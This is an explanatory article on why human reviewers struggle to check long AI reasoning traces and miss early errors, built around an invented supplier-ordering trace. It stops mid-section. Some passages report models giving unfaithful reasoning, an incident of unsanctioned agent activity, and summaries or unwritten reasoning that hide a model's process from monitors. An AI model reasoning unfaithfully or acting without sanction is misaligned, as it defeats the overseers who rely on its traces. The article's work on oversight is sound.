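# Human review of long AI reasoning traces: why length makes it harder and how early errors are missed

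## What a reasoning trace is and what a reviewer checks

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that an AI language model writes before it gives an answer or between the actions it takes. Models write traces mainly because doing so improves their results on problems that take several steps. People also read traces to judge whether to trust an answer and, when it is incorrect, to find where the reasoning went wrong.

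*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines the broader idea of externalised reasoning as reasoning whose explicit intermediate steps an observer can inspect. These steps can be symbols or records of tool use as well as prose. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the query (the question plus any documents supplied with it), the trace and the answer. A reviewer needs all three. They can check whether step 9 follows from step 8 using the trace alone, but they need the query to check whether the model is solving the right problem.

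Before review, somebody usually cuts a trace into steps, choosing a unit such as a sentence, a paragraph or an action. The simplest rule is to cut at blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this for *PROCESSBENCH*, a set of 3,400 step-by-step maths solutions with human error labels. The rule produced tiny fragments in some solutions and overloaded paragraphs in others, so they had a language model re-cut them all. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped steps into larger sections, one per sub-task, because their traces had too many steps for annotators to label comfortably one at a time. An error reported "in step 4" may therefore be in a single sentence or somewhere in a page of algebra, depending on how the trace was cut.

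### Short solutions, long traces and agent runs

A short worked solution starts from the givens and moves forward. The long traces of models trained to reason at length look more like rough working. The model tries an approach, writes that it may be wrong, goes back, checks a number and starts again.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, measured the difference on 100 maths problems that they gave to 15 models. They used GPT-5 to label the function of every sentence, after comparing its labels with those people had given to 7,067 sentences. They tested one model, Qwen-3-32B, both with and without its reasoning mode. Without it, the average response was 2,649 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which about 1% were exploration and 3% verification. With it, the average was 12,931 tokens, of which 12% were exploration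 and 11% verification. Exploration grew from 26 tokens to nearly 1,500. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures will have changed, but reasoning traces still differ in kind from ordinary responses.

Length changes what a label on a step can mean. In a short solution, a mistake usually invalidates the steps after it, so a checker can reasonably stop at the first one. In a long trace, the model may make a mistake at step 12, catch it at step 20 and finish correctly. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) defines two labelling rules for such cases. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake without fixing it counts as wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new, error-free approach, counts as right.

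They also tested three process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, on solutions that all reached the correct answer. When every step was right, the three models judged 98%, 93% and 79% of solutions correctly. When the solution contained a mistake and then corrected it, those figures fell to 88%, 59% and 27%. People may do better than these automated graders, but self-correction clearly adds its own difficulty.

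Backtracking is not in itself a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces from a small model on competition maths problems and found that an early, isolated repair was often compatible with correct reasoning. Incorrect traces more often showed backtracking that persisted and clustered late.

An agent is a model that uses tools to do things like run code, search files or place orders, so its trace also includes actions. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) divides each step of a coding agent's run into a thought, a response (a short statement of what the agent is doing), an action and an observation (what the tool returned). Observations often make up more than 70% of the text, so a reviewer spends much of the time scrolling past material that isn't reasoning. Agents can also fail in new ways, such as reasoning soundly and then editing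 the wrong line, or drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct tool result.

### Does it follow, and does it serve the task?

A reviewer checks a reasoning trace for logical consistency, which means that each step follows from what came before it, and for goal adherence, which means that the reasoning and actions keep to the task and constraints that were set. A trace can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

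A purchasing assistant receives this task: buy 240 units at the lowest cost, delivered within 10 working days. Supplier A charges £4.00 a unit and takes 13 calendar days. Supplier B charges £4.60 and takes 8. The assistant's trace runs as follows:

1. The goal is the lowest total cost, with delivery within 10 days.
2. Supplier A charges £4.00 a unit and takes 13 days; supplier B charges £4.60 and takes 8 days.
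3. A's 13 days are more than 10, so A is out.
4. B's 8 days are fewer than 10, so B meets the deadline.
5. From B, 240 units cost 240 × £4.60 = £1,104.
6. B is the only supplier that meets the deadline, so it is the cheapest valid choice.
7. Order 240 units from B for £1,104.

Step 1 leaves out the word "working" from the deadline of ten working days. Ten working days are 14 calendar days, so A would have delivered in time for £960, and the order costs £144 more than it should. If one accepts step 1, the later steps are correct, since thirteen is more than ten, the multiplication is right and the conclusion follows. A reviewer can see that the word is missing only by going back to the task.

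A trace can also have the right goal but bad arithmetic. Suppose one gets the deadline right and treats both suppliers as eligible, but works out 240 × £4.00 as £1,160. This leads to the same purchase from B at £1,104, but a reviewer could catch the error without rereading the task.

Lee and Hockenmaier's survey sorts the criteria in use into four: validity, coherence, groundedness and utility. A step is valid if it contains no error and coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs. Both criteria belong to logical consistency. Goal adherence begins with groundedness, which means that a step is true to the query. Step 1 above is not grounded. A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier also point out that researchers use "faithfulness" both for consistency with the query and earlier steps and for an accurate picture of the model's internal process. The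 term "goal adherence" avoids this confusion.

Instructions for annotating agent runs cover both questions. Annotators who labelled failed runs for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to point to an explicit mistake, such as violating the task instruction, contradicting an earlier observation, misusing a tool result or making an internally inconsistent claim.

Misreading the task is common enough to have its own entry in error lists. He and colleagues define "problem misunderstanding" as misinterpreting the requirements at the initial comprehension stage. The wider class of errors, which also includes misunderstood concepts, made up 15.7% of the errors in their maths sample and 20.4% in physics, chemistry and biology. Wang and colleagues give their annotators an example close to the supplier case. At step 1, an agent mistakes a request for a bug fix for a request for a new function, and all the code it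 then writes serves the wrong objective.

### Finding an error and placing it

Detection means correctly saying that a trace contains an error. Localisation means naming the step where the error is. A reviewer who rejects the supplier trace but blames the price calculation in step 5 has detected the error but failed to localise it. Flagging an error in a trace or step that has none is a false alarm.

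A correct final answer does not reliably indicate that the steps are correct. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found that 3.5% of those for grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set.

The first error is the earliest step that states or assumes something false or unwarranted. By the usual convention, which Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) followed when labelling physics traces in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a misstated problem counts as an error where it first appears. The first error in the supplier trace is therefore step 1, even if a reviewer considers "10 days" harmless shorthand until step 3, where the trace compares calendar days with the limit.

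An inherited error is a later step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake and is wrong only because of it. The idea comes from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), which calls it an "accumulation error" and contrasts it with a native error, such as a miscalculation, which is wrong in its own right. The paper's method links each step to the earlier steps it needs as premises, checks it against those alone, and then looks for sound steps that rest on a bad premise. In the supplier trace, steps 3, 6 and 7 all inherit the error in step 1, because step 3 rests on step 1, step 6 on step 3, and step 7 on step 6. Steps 2 and 5 are true whatever the deadline. Step 4 is harder to classify because it uses the misread limit but still reaches a true conclusion, since B does deliver in time. Mukherjee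 and colleagues would still count it as an accumulation error, because their definition requires only that a premise be wrong.

Researchers disagree on how to label these later steps. Zheng and colleagues regard their correctness as ambiguous and ask only for the earliest error. Yang and colleagues mark them wrong until a step corrects the mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues give them a separate label. A reviewer told only to "mark the wrong steps" in the supplier trace could mark one step or several and be correct under one of these schemes.

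Studies of failed agent runs often look instead for the decisive error, the step responsible for the failure. Wang and colleagues call a step decisive if replacing it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success, and they label the earliest such step. In the supplier trace, the misread deadline in step 1 is both the first error and the decisive one. If the trace had opened with a false but irrelevant remark about where supplier B is based, that remark would be the first error, and the misread deadline would still be the decisive one.

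Long traces contain many abandoned ideas, and a reviewer who marked every one as an error would mostly raise false alarms. A model can propose an approach, test it and drop it without ever claiming that it works. Suppose the assistant had paused after step 2 to check whether splitting the order would save money, noted that every unit moved from A to B adds 60p, and dropped the idea. That detour would contain no error. If it had also written that 120 units from B cost £532, that would be an error, because they cost £552, even though the plan was dropped. Such an error can do hidden damage, because the model may reject a good option because of it.

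Yeadon and colleagues use the same rule. The guideline in *TrajAudit* is more lenient. Annotators mark the step where the agent settles on a flawed direction, but not the incorrect hypotheses it only explored. Each rule fits its purpose, since an error in a branch the agent abandoned seldom causes the run to fail but is still a flaw in the written argument.

### Who does the reviewing

Much of the published evidence comes from annotators whom researchers pay to label traces for training or testing automated checkers. These annotators tend to be well qualified. He and colleagues hired master's and PhD graduates, 29 of them in mathematics, for about $15 per item. Each item went to three annotators and two junior reviewers, and five more people made spot checks. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics, who still hesitated when they were unsure how to approach a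 problem, so the researchers gave them worked solutions and reference answers, which are answers known or believed to be correct.

Other traces need a specialist reviewer. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces in Yeadon and colleagues' study. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of code security, describes a trace containing the claim that embedded null characters would make a program overflow its memory buffer. A jury of three AI models unanimously accepted the analysis, but a human expert rejected it because the functions involved all stop reading at the same null character.

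Safety evaluators read traces for signs that a model is doing something nobody sanctioned. METR, an independent evaluator, examined agents' reasoning when it investigated the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this incident arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned agent activity.

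Ordinary users check traces too, but less methodically. In the study behind *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), one participant began by asking whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third watched for repetition. Participants checked doubtful steps by searching the web or using their own knowledge. Starting with the plan might well lead a reader to step 1 of the supplier trace, but watching for repetition would not, because that trace has none.

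These groups do not always see the same text. Some providers release a summary instead of the raw trace. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction while making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, a provider might summarize the supplier trace as "the assistant compared both suppliers with the deadline and chose B", and readers of that summary would not see the error.

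Even a raw trace may not show what drove the answer, so a reviewer who finds no errors in it can't conclude that the model's computation was sound. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately, and found that some gave plausible arguments for the same answer to both. The rate of such pairs ranged from 0.04% for the most faithful model to about 13% for the least. OpenAI has since reported, in a disclosure that Davies and Bearman discuss, that the set of tasks its GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning has greatly expanded.

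## Why checking gets harder as a trace gets longer

Longer traces take longer to read. DeltaBench (He et al.), a test of how well AI systems find errors in long reasoning, uses 1,236 human-labelled traces that average 4,418 tokens, with the longest at 13,246. A token of English is roughly three quarters of a word, and Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, put the average silent reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the average trace takes about 14 minutes to read and the longest about 42. These are times for reading ordinary prose once, so a reviewer who works through the algebra needs longer.

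The DeltaBench traces come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Lengths reported since then vary widely with the model and the task. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on scoring the arguments in reasoning traces, reports average lengths from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 tokens in one experiment and 3,903 in another.

Hard problems produce much longer traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied traces from a small model, Qwen3-8B, working on the AIME, an American maths competition for school students. The traces average 8,743 words on the 2024 problems and 9,646 on the 2025 ones, or 37 and 41 minutes of reading. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) report an average of 11,382 tokens, or about 36 minutes of reading, for another small reasoning model on AIME problems. A comparable model without reasoning training averaged 1,172 tokens, or less than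 four minutes.

Agent runs can be even longer. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, raised the limit on its test of professional work from 100 turns to 250. Across all its tests, leading models spent 1.5 to 13.5 minutes per task generating text that a person would need many times longer to read.

### The arithmetic of length

A reviewer has to check whether steps are consistent with each other as well as whether each is right, because two steps that would be fine alone can contradict each other. A trace of n steps contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 steps make 45 pairs and 100 steps make 4,950. Three steps can also conflict when no two of them do. For example, an order can't leave on day 3, take eight days and arrive by day 10, although any two of those conditions are compatible. A hundred steps contain 161,700 triples.

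Nobody checks every pair of steps, and usually nobody needs to, because most steps depend on only a few earlier ones. That is why Mukherjee and colleagues could check each step against its premises alone. The supplier trace in the previous section has seven steps and 21 pairs, but only nine pairs link a step to one it uses. If every step used two earlier ones, a 100-step trace would have about 200 links, and the number would grow in proportion to length.

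Those links are hard to find because step 90 has 89 possible premises, and the text seldom states which ones the step depends on. Comparing pairs of steps would also miss some errors, like the one in the supplier trace, because they are mismatches between a step and the task.

The number of pairs also depends on how a trace is divided. The DeepSeek-R1 traces of 3,903 tokens in *TRACE* average 197 sentences, which makes 19,306 pairs. The QwQ-32B traces are longer but average only 40 sentences, or 780 pairs. The sections in He et al. average 16 per trace, or 120 pairs. But each section holds about 276 tokens, and a reviewer still has to check the reasoning inside it.

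False alarms also become more likely as a trace gets longer. If a careful reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and each flag is independent of the others, a sound trace of n steps passes without a flag with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five steps and 37% for 100. To keep that probability at 95% for 100 steps, the reviewer would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,000. Real flags tend to cluster, since a suspicious reviewer or a confusing trace produces several at once. More sound traces would then pass than the formula predicts, but long ones would still be less likely to pass than short ones.

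False alarms can also make a reviewer look better than they are. Suppose a 100-step trace contains one error that the reviewer cannot see. If they have an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other 99 steps, they will still reject the trace 63% of the time. Those rejections count as detections, although the reviewer never finds the error. A detection rate for long traces therefore means little without the rate at which the same reviewers reject sound ones.

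Finally, reviewers usually have limited time. Half an hour allows three minutes a step for a 10-step trace and 18 seconds a step for a 100-step trace. The median trace in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's 2024 set has 7,309 words, which is slightly too long to read once in half an hour. The median number of segments per trace in that set is 330, counting each non-empty line as a segment. The table shows how the three quantities change, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate and a 30-minute review.

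| Steps | Pairs of steps | Chance that a sound trace gets no flag | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 95% | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 120 | 85% | 1 minute 53 seconds |
| 100 | 4,950 | 37% | 18 seconds |
| 330 | 54,285 | 4% | 5 seconds |

False alarms would accumulate over a long trace even if the reviewer had plenty of time and judged the hundredth step as well as the first. A shortage of time is a separate problem that makes the reviewer's judgement of each step worse.

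Suppose two imaginary reviewers check traces of different lengths. Anna has unlimited time. Whatever the length of the trace, she catches a faulty step 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, so she passes 37% of sound 100-step traces. Ben has only 30 minutes. He never flags a sound step, so he passes every sound trace, but his chance of catching a faulty step drops from 90% in a 10-step trace to 50% in a 100-step trace.

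More time would help Ben, but Anna already has all the time she wants. She needs a second check on the steps she flags. If that check cleared 95% of her false alarms, her false-alarm rate would fall to 0.05% a step, and 95% of sound 100-step traces would pass. The second check might also clear some real errors, and a reviewer with limited time would have to shorten the first reading to fit it in, so reducing false alarms can increase missed errors.

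### Limits of memory and attention

The error rates so far have been assumptions. A real person's rates depend on how much they have to remember, how long they have been working and how often they find anything. The classic evidence comes from other tasks, such as remembering items, reading stories and searching pictures. It gives reason to expect that longer traces are harder to check, but it doesn't measure how much harder.

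In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping what they had to remember, and concluded that people can hold about four chunks in mind at once. A chunk is anything a person treats as a single unit, so an expert who sees a whole line of algebra as one familiar move can hold more of a proof in mind than a novice can.

Researchers still disagree about the nature of this limit. Bays and Husain (2008), in *Dynamic Shifts of Limited Working Memory Resources in Human Vision*, found that memory became steadily less precise as the number of items grew, with no sudden drop at four. They proposed that people divide a limited resource among the items. Ericsson and Kintsch argued in *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995) that skilled readers can readily access much more than four chunks, because they store what they read in long-term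 memory and use cues in the text to retrieve it.

A reviewer can still scroll back to compare step 90 with step 4, but a working-memory limit of four chunks makes them less likely to think of doing so.

Readers are also poor judges of whether they have followed a text. In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told people to look for contradictions in expository texts. They often missed one and still rated their understanding as high. If the same is true of reasoning traces, a reviewer's feeling that a trace made sense is weak evidence that it did.

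Readers sometimes react to a contradiction even when several sentences separate the conflicting statements. Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), in *Updating a Mental Model*, wrote stories in which, for example, Mary is a strict vegetarian but orders a cheeseburger several sentences later. People read the cheeseburger sentence more slowly than they did when the story had not made Mary a vegetarian. They had evidently remembered her diet, even though the sentences just before the order contained no hint of a problem.

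Albrecht and Myers (1995), in *Role of Context in Accessing Distant Information During Reading*, found that whether readers notice a conflict with earlier text can depend on a reminder. In their stories, a character did something that conflicted with a goal mentioned much earlier. Readers slowed down if the text repeated a detail from the earlier scene, but not if it left the detail out.

So the wording of a later step may matter as much as its distance from the earlier one. In the supplier trace, the number 10 appears both in the task and in step 3, which could remind a reader of the original deadline or reassure them because the numbers match. The experiments measured reading speed, and a reader can slow down at a sentence without reporting an error. The stories were also a few paragraphs long, while the AIME traces run to thousands of words.

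Attention may flag over a long review. In Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948 as *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a clock face in small jumps and reported the occasional double jump. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016) that such declines may reflect a growing reluctance to respond more than a reduced ability to see the signal. Reading a trace is also less monotonous than watching a pointer, and readers can rest or reread. Mackworth's result therefore supports taking breaks more than it supports any particular estimate of missed errors.

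People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among overlapping objects, a task modelled on luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged this result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They let people correct their last response, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. They used harder pictures, and people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they could correct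 their responses. People also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so they seem to have become less willing to report a target.

A reviewer who reacted to long, mostly sound traces in this way would raise fewer false alarms than the 1% calculation implies, but would miss more errors. The effect could also make published results look too good. Before labelling of the DeltaBench traces began, He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors. This saved the annotators time, but it also meant they could expect to find errors. Someone who reviews a reliable model's traces will find errors much less often, and even a faulty trace may have only one bad segment in 330.

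### What people take from a trace

Two studies asked people to read AI reasoning, although neither asked them to find errors. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which step in a trace influenced a later one. They used 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-32B had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence, had the model write the later sentence again, and counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed.

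Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a trace up to a target sentence and had to identify the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, that had influenced it. They also saw how the target would have begun if the model had not had the influential sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%, and taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy to only about 40%. A technical background did not help, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

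One of the questions shows why people did so badly. The problem asks for the price of 16 glasses when every second glass costs 60% of the usual $5. The model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on the step calculating 60% of $5. The correct choice was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted that remark, the model went straight to stating the total.

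The participants' answer was sensible if the question is what supports the conclusion, since the total depends on the price of the second glass and not on "Okay, let's see." But the experiment measured what changed the model's next sentence, which can differ from what justifies it. A score of 29% therefore does not mean that reviewers miss 71% of errors. The low score is a more serious problem for a safety evaluator who reads a trace to learn why a model did something, because a plausible account of which steps mattered is quite likely to be wrong.

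The study also provides little evidence about length. The questions went no further than the twentieth step of a trace, and the maths was easy. Accuracy did not fall over the session, even though the time people spent on each question dropped from about 81 seconds to 43. But scores were so close to chance that they had little room to fall.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people how demanding they found different kinds of trace. Everyone saw the same five questions about how events overlapped in time, and their answers. One group of 25 saw raw DeepSeek-R1 traces. The other groups saw summaries of those traces, explanations written after the fact, or traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

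On a five-point scale, readers of the raw traces rated mental demand at 4.65, while the groups reading the other three kinds rated it between 2.31 and 2.92. Frustration averaged 4.58 for the raw traces and at most 2.42 for the others. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, readers of the raw traces gave an average rating of 3.46, while the other groups gave at least 4.28. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a later paper covering a study of the same size, reports overall scores for the raw traces of 4.59 for mental load and 3.39 for interpretability.

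Length probably contributed to these ratings, since the summaries had to be under 100 words. But the texts also differed in style and directness, so the study cannot isolate the effect of length. Moreover, the ratings measured how hard the texts felt to read, and an easy text can still hide a mistake, as the one-line summary of the supplier trace does.

### Redundancy, and how automated checkers cope

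Much of what a reviewer reads in a long trace does not help to reach the right answer. Annotators for He and colleagues judged whether each section helped, and on average 27% of sections did not. In about 68% of the passages where a model reflected on its own work, the reflection did not lead to the right answer.

If the redundant sections are of typical length, skipping them would save nearly four of the 14 minutes an average trace takes to review. But a reviewer cannot tell which sections are redundant without reading them. A useless reflection can also mislead reviewers. If a model writes "let me double-check" and then repeats its mistake, the work appears to have been checked already.

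DeltaBench also shows that some automated checkers do worse on longer traces. He and colleagues asked language models to act as critics, reading a whole trace and listing every section with an error. The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its combined score on the two measures was 41%. Critics such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000.

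Process reward models, which score the sections one after another, performed about as well on long traces as on short ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the models not having to take in the whole text at once. But the best of them scored only 29%, so the result is weak support for checking a trace section by section. Most of the checkers were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A calculation error is often visible within a single line, while a reader may need to know the aim of the whole solution to recognise a bad strategy.

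These checkers are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Their decline on long traces may also be due to difficult maths rather than length, because long traces tend to come from harder problems and are wrong more often. Yi and colleagues found that incorrect traces were often longer than correct ones. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi discarded every trace over 12,000 words, the share of correct answers among the rest rose from 73% to 81% on the 2024 problems and from 65% to 72% on the 2025 ones.

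To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to vary it while keeping the error the same. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) did this in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, using AI judges that reviewed an agent's planned actions. In longer reviews, the judges rejected more plans, both good and bad, without getting better at telling them apart. The main cause was that the judges did not have the results of earlier actions in the longer reviews, and restoring those results recovered much of their accuracy. Accumulating false alarms would produce the same pattern of rejections, but they were not the main cause here.

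### When a longer trace is easier to check

According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces were easier to monitor, both for GPT-5 and for several of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. This is consistent with the arithmetic above because a monitor and a reviewer can have different jobs. A monitor looking for a particular kind of behaviour needs only one clear sign of it, and a longer trace has more places where that sign could appear, whereas a reviewer confirming that every step is sound has more to check with each extra step.

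How much a shorter trace helps a reviewer depends on what was removed. Yi and colleagues trained a small model to prefer its shortest correct solutions. On AIME problems, its average output fell from 11,382 tokens to 5,288, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 53%. The training reduced repetition, excessive self-checking and needless exploration of alternatives, so a reviewer would have less to read and would probably lose little of value.

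GPT-6 Astra's traces are short for a different reason. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared four frontier models on maths, science and coding problems, using proxies for the hidden original traces. Astra's traces were the shortest and least repetitive. They reached the answer more directly, with less trial and error, but left out elementary steps.

In one chemistry problem, the models had to count the valence electrons in a molecule with 12 carbon, 18 hydrogen and 6 oxygen atoms. Two models wrote that each carbon atom contributes four electrons, each hydrogen one and each oxygen six. Astra wrote only the sum, 48 + 18 + 36 = 102. A chemist can fill in the missing step at a glance, but somebody who doesn't know the numbers has to look them up before checking the sum.

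Luo and colleagues saw a similar divide when they gave the traces to other models. Stronger models used Astra's traces with little loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give the right answer even when the trace contained it.

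## How an error near the start can go unnoticed

A reviewer who checks each step of the supplier trace only against the steps it depends on will find nothing wrong, because all nine links between steps are sound. The mismatch is between the task and step 1, where "10 working days" became "10 days".

A reviewer can therefore check six of the seven steps carefully and still approve an order that costs £144 too much. The later steps use the shortened deadline, so checking that they follow from earlier steps can't reveal that the deadline is wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in algebra, where a solver works out x = 2 when x is really 3, then applies valid rules to the wrong value. Someone who checks only the rules will agree with every later line.

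*BIG-Bench Hard*, a 2022 collection of difficult test tasks, came with sample solutions for models to imitate. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that the first step in those samples was incorrect, an error found while preparing arithmetic traces for human labelling. The model had copied the step into every trace, and the researchers deleted it before annotators saw the traces.

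### What makes an opening mistake easy to accept

Models often restate the task before they start work, so misreadings of the task tend to come early. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,400 science solutions in which humans labeled every step, has an error category for misread questions and misapplied conditions. A misreading can look normal on the page, as with the missing "working" in step 1.

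People are poor at noticing what is missing from an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people recruited online one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted error: an omission (a skipped premise or inference), a contradiction, or an invented detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 39% of those with an omission. They also said yes for 16% of the sound explanations.

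An omission is harder to point to than a contradiction, which puts two incompatible statements in front of the reader. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing premise too obvious to state. That explanation doesn't apply to a dropped condition like "working", because dropping it changes the result. They also looked at explanations that six models had written without any planted errors, and omissions were the most common fault.

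Models also check their own work, but a correct check can still miss an early error. Suppose the purchasing assistant adds a final line: "Let me verify: 8 days is within the 10-day limit, and 240 × £4.60 = £1,104." Both statements are true. But the check compares the order with the deadline in step 1, not the one in the task, so it would pass even if step 1 had misread the task. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a similar pattern in a 97-step maths trace. The model seemed to notice that something was wrong and repeatedly tried to fix it locally, but the final answer still inherited an earlier error.

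An early error is also easier to miss when nothing looks wrong at the end. The supplier trace ends with a plausible order from a supplier that does deliver on time. If it had ended with a negative price, almost anyone would have gone back to find out why.

Confident wording can also make people less likely to flag an error. Park and colleagues wrote hedged, neutral and confident versions of their explanations. People flagged an error in 50% of the hedged versions, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. These rates seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was largest for omissions, which people already found hardest to spot.

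People who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report an error, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). Everyone answered the question about errors before the question about agreement, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement, rather than agreement making them careless.

Finally, some reviewers start from the answer. One might recalculate the £1,104, confirm that B meets the 10-day limit, and stop. To find the mistake, they would have to work back from step 7 through steps 6 and 3 to step 1, and then open the task. A maths undergraduate in the *When the Chain Breaks* study traced a faulty final answer back to its source, but she had a tool that drew the chain of dependencies.

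### A simple model of a missed error

A reviewer can catch an error where it occurs or later, when something conflicts with it. Let d be the chance of catching it where it occurs, m the number of later places that visibly conflict with it, and c the chance of noticing each conflict. If these chances are independent, the reviewer misses the error with probability (1 − d)(1 − c)ᵐ.

The table uses c = 0.2 and two values of d. The higher value might suit a slip that is visible in the trace, and the lower one a misreading that a reviewer can find only by checking the task. Both d values are made up for illustration.

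| Later clashes (m) | Chance of a miss if d = 0.6 | Chance of a miss if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The model gives a reason to expect that reviewers will catch early errors more often than late ones. An error in the last step has no steps after it, so m is zero and the reviewer gets one chance to catch it. An error in step 1 of a 100-step trace could lead to a visibly wrong result in any of the 99 later steps. If a number of buses comes out as 7.5, or a length comes out negative, the reviewer learns that something earlier was wrong.

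But later steps don't always clash with an early error. In the supplier trace, m is close to zero because the later steps build on the error without contradicting it. Only step 3, which compares calendar days with the limit, might alert a reader who remembers the task's exact wording.

A slightly different trace would be easier to review. Suppose the assistant had opened supplier A's quote and found a delivery time of "13 calendar days (9 working days)", and a calendar tool had then returned a deadline two weeks away. Each result would conflict with the decision to rule out A, and with d = 0.3 the chance of a miss would fall from 0.70 to 0.45.

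An agent's tool results come from outside its own reasoning, so agent runs may produce more clashes of this kind than pure maths does, though they don't always produce one. If the assistant searches for suppliers that deliver within 10 calendar days, the results will leave out A and seem to confirm that B is the cheapest.

The assumption of independence also overstates the reviewer's chance of catching the error. A reviewer who has accepted the 10-day deadline may explain away every later clash for the same reason. Suppose that half of reviewers have accepted it so completely that they notice no clashes, while the other half notice each one with probability 0.4. The average probability of noticing a clash is still 0.2, but with d = 0.6 and five clashes, the chance of a miss rises from 0.13 to 0.22. Extra clashes help only the reviewers who are still open to doubt, so the chance of a miss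 cannot fall below 0.20, however long the trace is.

### Attention is freshest at the start

The value of d may depend on position, because reviewers can tire or lose interest. The best evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before adding them to a project. Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top.

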